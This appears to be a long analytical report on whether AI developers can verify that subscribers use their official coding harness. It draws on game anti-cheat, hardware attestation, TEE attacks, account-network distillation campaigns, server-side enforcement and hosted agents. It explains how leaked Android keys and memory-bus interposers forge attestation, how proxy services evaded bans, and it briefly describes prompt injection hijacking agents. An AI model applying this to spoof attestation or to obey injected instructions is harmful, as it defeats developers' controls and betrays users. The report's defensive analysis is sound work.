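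Publishers have also targeted cheat sellers. Collins and colleagues found in 2024 that lawsuits had a limited effect. All the sites that Bungie sued over Destiny 2 were still in business, though only one still sold a cheat for that game. Kicevski (2026) reports in *Call of Duty's RICOCHET Team Details Its Fight Against an $8.5 Billion* that Activision had since disrupted more than 375 resellers and helped to shut down 31 main suppliers. Activision also issued more than 70,000 new hardware bans in August 2026, which suggests that demand for cheats continued.

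### What honest players pay

Every player installs the monitor, including the great majority who never cheat. A fault in a kernel driver can crash the whole computer, not just one program. When Riot added Vanguard to League of Legends, PC Gamer reported complaints of crashes, computers stuck restarting and a few that would not work at all. Riot replied that fewer than 0.03% of players had reported problems and that Vanguard had not caused the worst of the cases Riot had resolved.

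A monitor can also change the security of the computer it runs on. In *Watching the Watchers*, a 2025 conference talk, Collins, Muench and Chothia showed that Vanguard suppresses part of the protection Windows applies to its own kernel so that it can install traps for cheats there. They admired the engineering and argued that a PC is almost never as secure as when it is running Fortnite or Valorant. That may be right, but the player still depends on Riot's skill and good faith. Slides from a 2024 Black Hat talk, headed "anti-cheats are software too", list the driver that came with Genshin Impact alongside other companies' drivers. Cheats and malware both get into the kernel through flaws in signed drivers, so a flaw in an anti-cheat driver is also useful to criminals who have no interest in games.

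Since June 2026, Riot has offered a less intrusive option in which Vanguard loads only when the player starts a Riot game. The PC must have Windows 11 25H2 and a full set of hardware protections. Windows then keeps a tamper-evident list of the drivers loaded since start-up, so Vanguard no longer has to run from start-up to monitor them. About 35% of players already met the conditions, and about 3% had hardware that never could. Tom's Hardware's *Riot Vanguard finally drops its controversial always-on requirement for anti-cheat* (2026) notes that two of the required protections slow games slightly and that one can disable older accessories.

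A driver written for Windows does not run on Linux, so a game that requires one excludes Linux users unless the publisher builds a Linux version. Publishers lose few customers this way, because about 97% of people on Steam used Windows in 2023. On Windows, a PC that fails Activision's attestation can join only one Black Ops 7 playlist and one casual Warzone mode, and the same restriction applies to anyone grouped with that PC's owner. Activision acknowledges that some PCs fail because of hardware or firmware problems that only the manufacturer can fix.

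A machine can also pass a security check when it should fail. In December 2025 ItsGamerDoc, who works on anti-cheat at Riot, disclosed that some modern motherboards reported to Windows that a protection against rogue hardware was active when it had not started properly. Sarvepalli (2025), writing for the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, credits two Riot employees with the discovery and lists affected manufacturers. Riot began blocking some players until they updated their firmware. It told them that a block did not necessarily mean it suspected them of cheating, only that their configuration was too similar to a cheater's.

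Of the harms anti-cheat software causes, wrongful bans are the hardest to measure. In September 2026 Activision admitted that it had wrongly banned FormaL, a professional Call of Duty player, during a beta, when two separate detections overlapped. It quickly reversed the ban. Parreno (2026), in *Call of Duty RICOCHET Team Just Admitted They Placed An Erroneous Player*, reports that the RICOCHET team had never before admitted a false ban, and asks whether a player without an audience would have been treated the same way.

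EA claims a false-positive rate below 1% but doesn't say what it is a percentage of. If fewer than 1% of its bans are mistaken, the harm is small. But if the system flags just under 1% of honest players, that could be more than half a million of the 57.1 million people it covers.

### Where a coding tool differs from a game

Cheating harms other players, who notice it. During the first two days of the Battlefield 6 open beta, players reported 104,000 suspected cheaters, according to DSOGaming. These reports help the publisher improve its detection, and players have a reason to accept an intrusive monitor because it protects their own matches. An AI subscriber gains almost nothing from checks on other subscribers' harnesses, except perhaps faster service, and cannot see which harnesses they use.

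Publishers can also tolerate a good deal of failure, since most matches are still fair. Riot is proud of a cheating rate of 0.7%, and EA has published one above 3%. An AI developer protecting its prices could accept similar rates, because a few subscribers on the wrong client cost it little. It could not accept them for a rule meant to prevent something dangerous, where a single violation might matter.

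A cheat has to interfere with the publisher's program, because almost nobody could write a replacement for Valorant. The monitor can look for that interference. A harness such as Claude Code is much simpler than a game, and several good ones are free. Someone who prefers OpenCode can use it without tampering with Claude Code or even installing it, so a monitor guarding Claude Code would find nothing wrong. The monitor would help only if Anthropic's server refused every request that lacked proof from it, and that proof would need the same protection on the user's machine as any other secret.

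The largest difference from games is what customers would accept on their machines. Programmers routinely use debuggers, virtual machines and drivers still under development, all of which anti-cheat software treats as suspicious. Many work on Macs or Linux, and many run coding agents on rented servers or in temporary environments that have no TPM of their own. Their computers also hold their employer's source code and passwords, so the employer's security team would have to approve a driver with full access to both, from a firm that already receives much of the code.

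A player who refuses to install Vanguard loses access to a game that only Riot offers, but a programmer who refused a kernel monitor could quickly switch to another AI developer. OpenAI already lets subscribers use its models through outside harnesses. An employer could require a kernel monitor on computers it owns, but few AI developers could require one of individual customers without losing them.

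## Device attestation backed by hardware

Phones, Macs, recent PCs and some server processors have a built-in component called a hardware root of trust. It holds a key that the owner is not meant to extract, and it uses the key to sign statements about the machine. An AI developer could use these statements instead of installing its own monitor. This addresses the main weakness of software checks, because the secret is no longer stored in a program that the subscriber can take apart.

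### From a key in the chip to the server's decision

Suppose a developer wants proof that its own harness is sending a request from a subscriber's machine. Platforms differ in the details, but the exchange runs roughly like this:

1. The chip generates a pair of keys. The private key stays inside, so software can ask the chip to sign something but cannot copy the key.
2. The maker certifies that the private key is in genuine hardware. A chain of certificates connects this statement to a root certificate that the maker publishes.
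3. The machine measures its software by computing a hash of each component before the component runs.
4. The developer's server sends a nonce, and the chip signs the nonce together with the measurements.
5. The server checks that the certificates lead to the maker's root and that the maker has not revoked any of them. It then checks the signature, the nonce and the measurements, and accepts or refuses the request.

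On a PC, the TPM keeps the measurements in registers that software cannot set directly. Software can only add to a register, and the TPM then computes

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. As Sokolov explains, the final value depends on the exact sequence of components that loaded. A modified bootloader can record false measurements of whatever it loads next, but it cannot erase the measurement that the layer before it took.

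The signed statement can also cover application data. In Sokolov's experiment, the TPM signed a hash of the agent's recorded result along with the nonce, so a forged result failed the check. A harness could have the TPM sign a hash of each request in the same way, so that nobody could attach a valid report to a different request.

The server has to validate the attestation certificates. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns developers not to do this on the phone that produced them, because a compromised operating system could make the validation succeed.

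Hardware stops the owner from copying the key, but the owner can still use it. Ganesan (2026) points out in *Agent Authenticator* that most desktop operating systems cannot attest which process requested a signature. An imitation client on the same computer could therefore get signatures from the same chip. The protection depends on who decides which programs may use the key. On a phone, the manufacturer's operating system decides, but on most PCs anyone with administrator rights can override the decision, and at home that person is the subscriber.

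### What each platform attests

| System | What a valid report shows | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| TPM in a PC | Which firmware and operating system components loaded, and in what order | The chip's maker |
| Apple's App Attest | A genuine build of a registered app, on genuine Apple hardware | Apple |
| Android key attestation | A key held in secure hardware, and the state in which the phone started | Google |
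| Google's Play Integrity | An app that matches the copy on Google Play, on a certified and unmodified phone | Google |
| Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | The code loaded into a shielded program or virtual machine | Intel or AMD |

A TPM report mainly describes how the computer started. It covers an application only if the operating system measures applications too, which Linux can do. The developer would also need a list of acceptable measurements for every combination of firmware, drivers and operating system that its customers use, work that Activision left to Microsoft. A programmer who compiles their own Linux kernel will have measurements that aren't on any list.

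App Attest comes closer to what an AI developer wants, because it identifies the app. Apple presents it as a defence against modified copies of an app that send valid-looking requests, such as false quiz results. The app's maker has to register the app with Apple. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* describes how the server checks the attestation once, keeps the app's public key and uses it to verify later signed requests. A harness could sign each request to the model in the same way.

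Apple extended App Attest to macOS 27 in 2026. In the forum thread *macOS support?*, an Apple engineer confirms that it will work the same on all Apple platforms, although Apple says it does not cover every type of app extension. Support is less certain for programs that run from the command line or in the background, as coding harnesses often do. In *DCAppAttestService.isSupported always returns false on macOS 27*, a developer reports that the service was unavailable on an M4 Mac to every kind of process he tried, including a background daemon. This is a single report, and the cause may be a bug that Apple has since fixed.

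Key attestation is one of two services that Android offers. A valid chain of certificates shows that a key is in hardware "that Google believes to be secure", what kind of hardware it is, and what properties the key has. *Aegon* (2026), a proposed system for AI agents on phones, gives more weight to StrongBox, a separate tamper-resistant chip, than to the TEE. Phones that launched before Android 7.0 can produce a similar report, but they sign it with a key that is public in Android's source code. A verifier that doesn't check the root certificate would therefore accept a forgery, just as Sokolov's verifier accepted an emulated TPM.

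Google's Play Integrity service builds on such signals. The phone gathers evidence, and Google's servers assess it and return a signed verdict on the app, the device and the user. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) describes two modes. The older one makes a fresh assessment for each request, which is slow. The newer one reuses recent results and ties each verdict to a hash of the request, which would suit a harness that contacts the server hundreds of times in one task. Google has suggested that apps using Play Integrity see 80% less unauthorised use. The figure is Google's own and covers only apps whose makers chose to adopt the service.

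Server TEEs give the most detailed evidence, since the hardware measures the same code that it shields. Intel's SGX measures and shields part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do so for a whole virtual machine. But *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in recent years from TEEs on PC-type hardware to TEEs on server processors. A subscriber's laptop is therefore unlikely to have this kind of protection.

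### Leaked Android keys

A phone needs an attestation key to certify the keys made on it. Google (2019) explained that manufacturers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install an attestation key supplied by Google at the factory. Many phones shared each of these "batch" keys. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that sharing protects privacy, because a key unique to one phone would let every service that received it track the owner.

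Some manufacturers failed to protect these keys. Android's development tools allow unencrypted key files for testing. According to A-SIT Plus, which makes software for verifying attestations, such files leaked when a manufacturer or supplier used them outside testing. Anyone with a leaked key can make a modified phone produce reports that look genuine. Google forbids unencrypted keys on phones for sale, but A-SIT Plus says Google cannot fully automate checking for them.

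Google responds to a leaked key by adding it to a public revocation list, typically within several days of discovering the leak. It may wait if it can safely give the affected phones new keys, and it considers how many phones a revocation would affect. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that keys sold in the Android modding scene often keep working for only days to a couple of weeks once they are widely used. It regards many offers of "working" keys as effectively scams, since Google has often revoked the key already or soon will.

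These lifetimes are no longer than those of some software protections described earlier. However, Google monitors for leaked keys and publishes the results to every verifier, so an AI developer would not have to find the leaks itself. Revoking a batch key, though, makes every uncompromised phone that shares it fail attestation, as happens with televisions when a video service revokes the key of a popular model.

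A-SIT Plus expects leaked keys to do little harm in most deployments. Criminals who want to spread malware widely would need a steady supply of fresh keys, and phishing is cheaper. Owners who modify their own phones and want to pass a check benefit most from leaked keys, and services that use attestation to control access are the most exposed. An AI developer that admitted only attested clients would be running one of these services, and its adversary would be an owner with a modified phone.

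Google has since changed the system so that phones launching with Android 16 obtain short-lived certificates over the internet instead of receiving a factory key. Google can revoke one phone without affecting others, and it says that key leaks do not affect the new system. Older phones keep their factory keys, so a developer has to accept the weaker evidence or turn their owners away. Google also moved phones that use the new system to a new root certificate by 10 April 2026, and a server whose operator had not added it would have rejected genuine phones.

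Leaked keys affect Play Integrity too, because its strongest verdict depends directly on key attestation, as GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* notes. GrapheneOS makes an alternative version of Android and wants apps to use key attestation without Play Integrity, so it has an interest in the argument, but it is right about the dependence. The guide recommends that a service store each phone's key when the phone first connects and require the same key afterward. A key that later leaks from another phone then can't be used to impersonate this one. The method does less against a dishonest owner, who can present a false report when the phone first connects.

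### Physical attacks on server chips

In September and October 2025, two research groups published three attacks on server TEEs. A team from KU Leuven, with colleagues in Britain, announced Battering RAM on 30 September. A group mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue published WireTap and then extended it as TEE.fail. All three attacks require physical access to the inside of the computer.

The table draws on the researchers' figures, The Hacker News (2025) on WireTap, and SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*. The vendors' replies are in those news reports, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), and two AMD notices, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

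| Attack | Systems affected | Equipment cost | Access needed | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Brief physical access | Out of scope, and AMD planned no fix |
| WireTap | SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | Physical access | Intel called it out of scope |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Out of scope, and AMD planned no fix |

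Chuang and colleagues built their attack equipment from second-hand parts that a hobbyist could buy, while earlier work they cite put the price of similar equipment at about $170,000. With their equipment, they extracted the attestation keys from Intel machines that had a fully trusted, up-to-date status. They could then use those keys to sign valid-looking reports for computers with no protection at all. Every other step of the exchange would work as designed, but the result would be wrong.

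Intel and AMD do not dispute that the attacks work. They say they never promised to protect these chips from someone with physical access, and Intel urges customers to keep servers in secure places. That is reasonable for a data centre, which can limit physical access with locks, cameras and staff contracts, but it does not help against a subscriber, who always has physical access to their own machine. Microsoft designed the Xbox One to withstand attacks by its owner, but Intel and AMD did not design their server TEEs to do so.

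The customers' response relies on the same assumption. After the disclosure, according to Chuang and colleagues, operators of systems that depend on TEEs began verifying that the hardware was in a known cloud facility, and some are building lists of individual approved processors. An AI developer could apply such a rule to agents that run in a rented data centre, but not to a laptop at home.

Vendors sometimes fix weaknesses they have called out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* acknowledges another attack that requires physical access, and AMD issued updates for several server processors on 2 December 2025 as an extra precaution. AMD could do this because the weakness was in firmware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to fix the memory encryption in its current processors with an update, so they expect this type of attack to remain possible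 for the foreseeable future.

On 31 March 2026, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies said he had extracted an important SGX key from a machine with Gemini Lake, an older Intel consumer platform. Intel (2026) replied that the work seemed to extend research it had already addressed, using weaknesses, some dating from 2017, on machines without the latest fixes. If so, a verifier could refuse outdated machines. But the owner chooses which old computer to use, and a refusal would also exclude honest customers who own the same model.

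### Machines with no common attester

Even if attestation hardware were never broken, many machines would remain uncovered. Programmers run coding agents on desktops, Macs, Linux servers and temporary build machines, and no single service attests all of them. A TPM and App Attest produce different evidence about different things, and some of these machines can provide neither.

Ganesan's proposal converts each vendor's evidence into one of four grades, so a service can write its rules without studying every format.

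| Grade | Where the agent's keys are | Typical machine |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 | In a TEE that also isolates the agent's code, with the runtime measured | Confidential virtual machine in the cloud |
| AL2 | In dedicated secure hardware, with the host's software not isolated | Laptop with a TPM or Secure Enclave |
| AL1 | In a platform keystore without hardware isolation, or only a cloud identity | Ordinary cloud environment |
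| AL0 | In software | Anything else |

A laptop typically reaches grade AL2, which shows that the key is well protected but not which harness is using it. Only AL3 includes a measurement of the runtime, and it requires a type of machine most subscribers do not own. The grades are somewhat coarse, since Ganesan puts App Attest in AL2 even though it also identifies the app, which is the fact an AI developer would care about most.

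A developer must also decide how to treat customers whose machines cannot attest. Turning them away would lose people who run agents on servers, including some of its heaviest users. Admitting them on the same terms would let an imitator bypass the check by claiming to run on such a server. The developer could instead charge them API prices, making attestation a condition of the subscription discount. That would fit its interest in price but annoy honest subscribers who work on Linux.

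Attestation has spread slowly among phone apps, even where the platform offers it to everyone. MacDonald and Herwig examined 125,421 Android app packages downloaded in April 2025 and found that about 90% contained no reference to Play Integrity or its predecessor, SafetyNet. The share was 89.7% among banking apps and 95% among games. These percentages do not measure security directly, because many apps have no server to protect and the study searched the apps' code without running them.

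Three quarters of the banking apps that did use attestation referred only to SafetyNet, which Google had switched off in January 2025. MacDonald and Herwig infer that these apps either did not rely on it for anything essential or let users through when the check failed. An AI developer would face the same pressure to let users through, since a strict check locks out paying customers whenever the attestation service has a fault.

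### A genuine client that another program drives

Attestation can also succeed without showing the developer that an outside program is driving the harness. If the program drives the unmodified harness, as Google's December terms for Antigravity allow, the harness is still genuine, the machine is healthy and the signature is valid.

The developer still gets telemetry and efficient reuse of earlier work, which outside harnesses often lack. But the always-on use that strains a flat-rate plan can continue, and the developer can't tell from the attestation evidence whether the input comes from the outside program or from a person typing quickly.

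Kurtz and Krawiecka explain that proof of a program's code amounts to proof of its behaviour when the program is fixed and follows a predictable path. An AI agent chooses its actions as it goes, so proof of its code is weak evidence of what it will do. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest measuring an agent's complete set of tools when a session begins, which would at least show that nobody had added to it or altered it. They call the idea speculative and note that individually harmless tools may be combined to do something nobody approved.

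A developer might ask for evidence that a person is present, which phones can provide well. *I-HITL* (2026) describes Countersign, a system in which a person approves an AI agent's actions. On Android, the phone's hardware allows Countersign's signing key to work only after a fingerprint or similar check. The hardware records that the check succeeded, but not what was on the screen at the time. Countersign therefore requests a new Play Integrity verdict with every approval to make sure that a genuine app displayed the request.

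The same technique would work poorly for a coding plan. In Countersign the person wants the protection, whereas a subscriber who runs an outside agent wants to help it pass the check. They could touch the sensor once and leave the agent running overnight. Requiring a fingerprint at every step would prevent this, but it would also make the approved harness useless for long tasks, which are the reason many people pay for it.

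### Attestation designs for AI agents

Several research designs from 2025 and 2026 apply attestation to agents. Most protect the agent's owner or an outside party that deals with the agent. None of the designs described here is meant to protect an AI developer from its own customer.

Turning on all the protections in ATI, the simulated system described earlier, raised the share of attacks it stopped from 43% to 84%. One of the clearest gains came from the attestation check, which caught every case in which someone had swapped the agent's model, while the earlier protections had caught none. However, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* did not build a hardware root of trust.

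The released version of ATI is closer to the developer's situation, because one organisation checks what another is running. The caller's host produces a signed report, and the receiving organisation compares it with a record of the approved model, tools and prompt. But the caller's organisation writes that record, and the system cannot detect a false report from a compromised host. Both arrangements can work between partners who want to cooperate. An AI developer would have to write the list of approved clients itself and assume that some hosts deliberately send false reports.

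Omega, the cloud system described earlier, runs on real hardware, using AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia's H100 graphics processor. It aims to protect users from a cloud operator that controls the host's operating system, storage and network. It extends attestation to the graphics processor that runs the model, which ordinary confidential virtual machines leave exposed. Measuring everything for each action would be slow, so Omega reuses the measurements of parts that do not change and measures only the agent and its data each time.

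However, *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* excludes physical attacks, and cloud operators have physical access to their machines. Two physical attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, affect SEV-SNP. Omega's users therefore still have to trust the operator to keep its technicians from tampering with the machines. This is probably acceptable for most customers of a large cloud company, since such tampering would be hard to justify commercially.

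*Aegon* is unusual because it has a device give evidence to someone other than its owner. It covers agents on Android phones that read web pages while they work. The phone signs a receipt for each access with a key in its secure hardware, and publishers can check the receipts. Each publisher sees a different identifier for the same phone, so publishers cannot combine their records to follow one user. The design protects publishers, but an AI developer could borrow its method of hiding a device's identity. However, most coding agents do not run on phones.

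Ganesan's Agent Authenticator is the most relevant to coding tools, because it is meant for the laptops where coding agents run. It addresses credential theft. Agents commonly use passwords and tokens stored in files on the developer's machine, where malware can copy them. In one 2025 incident, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The proposed authenticator is a background program that keeps a separate hardware-bound key for each service, which the agent never holds. It signs on the agent's behalf, within limits that a named person has approved with a passkey.

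The authenticator would sign only for processes that it started itself. An AI developer would want this check because it ties the key to a particular program. But the check is software, and Ganesan states that an adversary with administrator rights can defeat it. The threat model excludes such an adversary. That makes sense for protecting owners from malware, but it also excludes a subscriber on a personal machine, who is normally its administrator. Nobody has built the full system yet, so there are no measurements of how well it works or how much delay it adds.

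A hardware-bound login could still help an AI developer limit account sharing. A subscriber could no longer send copies of the login token to other people. They would have to route everyone's requests through their own computer, which is more work and puts all the traffic in one place, where the developer can see its volume.

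## What the developer's own servers can enforce

A developer can measure how much an account uses without trusting the customer's machine, because every request has to reach the developer's server with a credential attached and the model's answer has to come from there. The customer does not control that server, so they cannot take apart its checks or interfere with the software and hardware the checks run on. These checks are limited by the information the server receives, since the client writes much of it and some of the facts a rule depends on are never sent.

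### Price and plan limits

The server accurately counts the tokens it processes, whichever client sent the request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists API prices for the company's most capable generally available model. A million tokens cost $8 as input and $40 as output. Input that the server has kept from an earlier request costs $0.20 per million tokens, one-fortieth of the price of new input.

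This difference addresses one of the reasons Anthropic gave in April for treating outside harnesses separately, that they reuse too little earlier work. Suppose a harness sends the same 100,000 tokens a hundred times during a task. The input costs $80 if the server processes it all afresh each time, and about $3 if the server reuses it after the first request. At API prices, the customer with the wasteful harness pays the difference.

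A flat-rate plan doesn't charge by the token, but the developer can cap usage. Anthropic's five-hour and weekly limits apply to any client because the server counts the usage. If the caps were low enough, the developer could afford a subscriber who used every token, and the choice of client would hardly matter. But low caps would also restrict people who use Claude Code heavily, since a cap applies to the whole account.

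A developer that wants to charge more for outside clients than for its own still has to tell the two kinds of client apart, unless it sets the price by credential, as Anthropic did with its October credits.

### Who may use the model

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released two models that differ mainly in who can use them. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same price per token for both. Anthropic decides on its own servers which accounts may use Mythos, so a customer without approval cannot get access to it by modifying or imitating Claude Code.

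Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how security professionals get this access. There are three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Individuals can apply as well as organisations.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 people.
- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 people. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

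Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires applicants to prove who they are with a physical government ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, holds the images.

Anthropic can enforce some of the programme's conditions itself. In its API console, the two higher tiers work only with API keys turned off, and if an organisation exceeds its number of seats, all its workspaces lose the special access. Anthropic relies on the organisation's word for other conditions, including background checks, controls on outgoing network traffic and the use of devices it controls. The programme's rules use the word "attest" for these, meaning an ordinary assurance from the organisation rather than signed evidence from a machine. A false assurance is risky for a firm that has given Anthropic its registered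 name and address and wants to keep its access.

Vetting takes time, so it suits a small group better than millions of subscribers. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand has delayed Red Team decisions. The company asks ordinary users for identity documents only in a few situations.

A rule about users can also depend on a fact that the developer has never collected. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no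 reliable way to check every user. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Payment details and network addresses suggest where a customer is, but they do not prove nationality. Client-side attestation would not have helped either, because a report signed by a laptop's chip contains nothing about the owner's nationality. Anthropic would have needed a passport from each user or an employer's assurance about its staff.

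### Networks of false accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using false accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers to distill Claude, and the company does not sell commercial access in China.

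Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The labs bought access from proxy services that resell Claude. One service ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the service replaced it.

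These totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account. A coding harness can contact the server hundreds of times in a single task, so volume alone would not have made an average account look suspicious. Moonshot had only hundreds of accounts, which must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, but a busy programmer could reach that too.

Anthropic found the networks by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. Tens of thousands of nearly identical prompts arrived through hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic also used network addresses and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but MiniMax still collected 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new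 model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* reports that in June Anthropic alleged 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts. By September Anthropic had named seven laboratories, and ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts one Alibaba campaign at 151 million exchanges. These are Anthropic's own figures. The company may have become better at finding such traffic, and some of the traffic may predate the stricter account checks it announced in February. The figures still show that a determined organisation can obtain answers on a very large scale before the developer stops it.

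Two of the methods reported in September are especially hard to detect. ClawBeat mentions stolen credit cards and API keys, and a stolen key belongs to a real customer who would pass any identity check. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, laboratories also sent their own customers' prompts to Claude and passed off the answers as their own. Those prompts came from people with real tasks, so their content would have looked much like ordinary use.

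Stricter identity checks would make such networks more expensive, since a service with 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 plausible identities. They would also require every honest customer to hand over identity documents, and would do little about companies with legitimate branches abroad, which can present genuine registration numbers. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names Ant Financial and ByteDance among the firms that allegedly reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries and cloud services.

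The proxy services spread their requests over Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, where customers may use any software they like. Requiring attestation only for subscription logins would have left both routes open.

### What the model is used for

The model can act on the forbidden part of a request only if that part reaches the server, so the developer can screen it there whichever client sent it. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that a weaker model would answer queries on some topics. Fable 5.2 works similarly. In most applications, Opus 4.8 answers the queries that its cybersecurity safeguards flag, and Opus 5 answers those that its biology safeguards flag. A subscriber can't avoid these safeguards by switching from Claude Code to OpenCode, whereas the rule against cloning games apparently depended on Claude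 Code inserting text into the prompt.

Screening also catches harmless requests. Anthropic said that it had set the June safeguards cautiously and that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including both justified and mistaken interventions. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and it attributes the small gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

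Some requests are acceptable from one person and dangerous from another. For example, a hospital's security team and a criminal may ask in identical words how to exploit the same flaw in a program. Screening the text cannot distinguish such requests, so Anthropic combines screening with vetted access.

A customer can also divide a forbidden project into parts that look harmless. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse may spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that examines each exchange and immediately discards it will miss the pattern. Since Fable 5, Anthropic has therefore kept prompts and answers for 30 days by default, then deleted them automatically unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

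Many companies, especially in regulated industries, had previously arranged for Anthropic to store none of their data. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is meant to satisfy them. The customer's activity data stays in its own cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of it for signs of serious misuse, and any warnings go to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer must now provide staff to handle them.

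This arrangement should work well against a thief with an employee's password, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It is weaker when the customer itself is breaking the rules, since the customer would receive the warning and controls the storage that holds the evidence. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a different arrangement that OpenAI has been testing, in which the customer can keep the data and OpenAI receives a narrowly defined safety signal without the prompts or answers. OpenAI would at least learn of a problem, but it would have less evidence for deciding whether the signal was a mistake.

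### Safety features in the harness

A developer's servers are least useful for checking permission prompts, sandboxes and local logs. The developer can inspect every command the model writes for the harness before it leaves the server. The server has no view of whether the harness then asks for approval or uses a sandbox, and the client controls what result it sends back.

The developer can make the model refuse the most destructive commands, whichever client is used. But the harm a command does can depend on where it runs. Deleting a folder is routine in a temporary workspace, while on a company's main server it could destroy the only copy of its records. A server that receives only text often lacks the information to distinguish these cases, but a permission prompt lets a person who knows the difference decide.

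### Running the harness on the developer's machines

The strongest alternative to client-side attestation is to run the harness on the developer's own servers. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes one such service, Claude Managed Agents. The customer specifies a task, the tools and the limits on the agent, and Anthropic runs the harness. Commands run separately in a container, an isolated workspace that Anthropic also hosts by default. The service logs every model call, tool call and result.

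Anthropic does not need evidence that this harness is genuine, because it started the program itself. It also knows which permission settings apply and what the agent did in the container. It can change the harness for all customers at once, instead of accepting old versions until they update. For example, Anthropic added a feature to its harness to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from rushing to finish as it neared its context limit, and the next model, Opus 4.5, no longer needed it.

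Customers can still start sessions from a script and leave them running overnight, but the developer can charge for the time as well as the tokens. They can also avoid the hosted harness, since Anthropic still sells plain API access to people who want to build their own. A developer that wanted its harness's safety features to apply to everyone would have to stop selling plain API access, and would lose the customers who depend on it.

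The main drawback of hosting is reduced privacy. A local harness already sends the developer much of the code it reads, but a hosted one also keeps the workspace and a full record of the session on the developer's servers. Some customers cannot accept this. Anthropic's healthcare privacy agreement covers Claude Code on a customer's own computers under a configuration for HIPAA, the US law on medical records, but that configuration excludes cloud sessions. Hosting does improve the customer's security in one way, because Managed Agents keeps passwords and tokens in a vault separate from the code that the model writes.

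A hosted container also lacks most of what is on a programmer's own computer, such as unfinished changes, local databases and attached test devices. Customers can copy files into it or connect it to their systems. They can also run the commands on their own infrastructure while Anthropic runs the harness. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced these "self-hosted sandboxes" as a public beta, and tunnels into customers' private networks as a research preview. Both restore access to local data, but while Anthropic would know which commands its harness had sent, it would again depend on the customer's computer to report what they did.

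Hosting costs little. TrueFoundry, which promotes a competing harness, puts the charge for Managed Agents at $0.08 per active hour on top of tokens, or about $58 for an agent that works nonstop for 30 days. The tokens would cost far more, since customers pay for them by use and some of the usual API discounts do not apply. A subscriber who moved heavy work from a flat-rate plan to this service would therefore pay much more, mainly because they would lose the flat rate.

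### Checking what the agent does

Controlling the machine does not guarantee that an agent behaves as its owner intended, because agents act on the text they read. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a file or web page, and an agent that reads them may follow them. Attestation of the program would still succeed, because the agent's code is unchanged and its credentials are valid.

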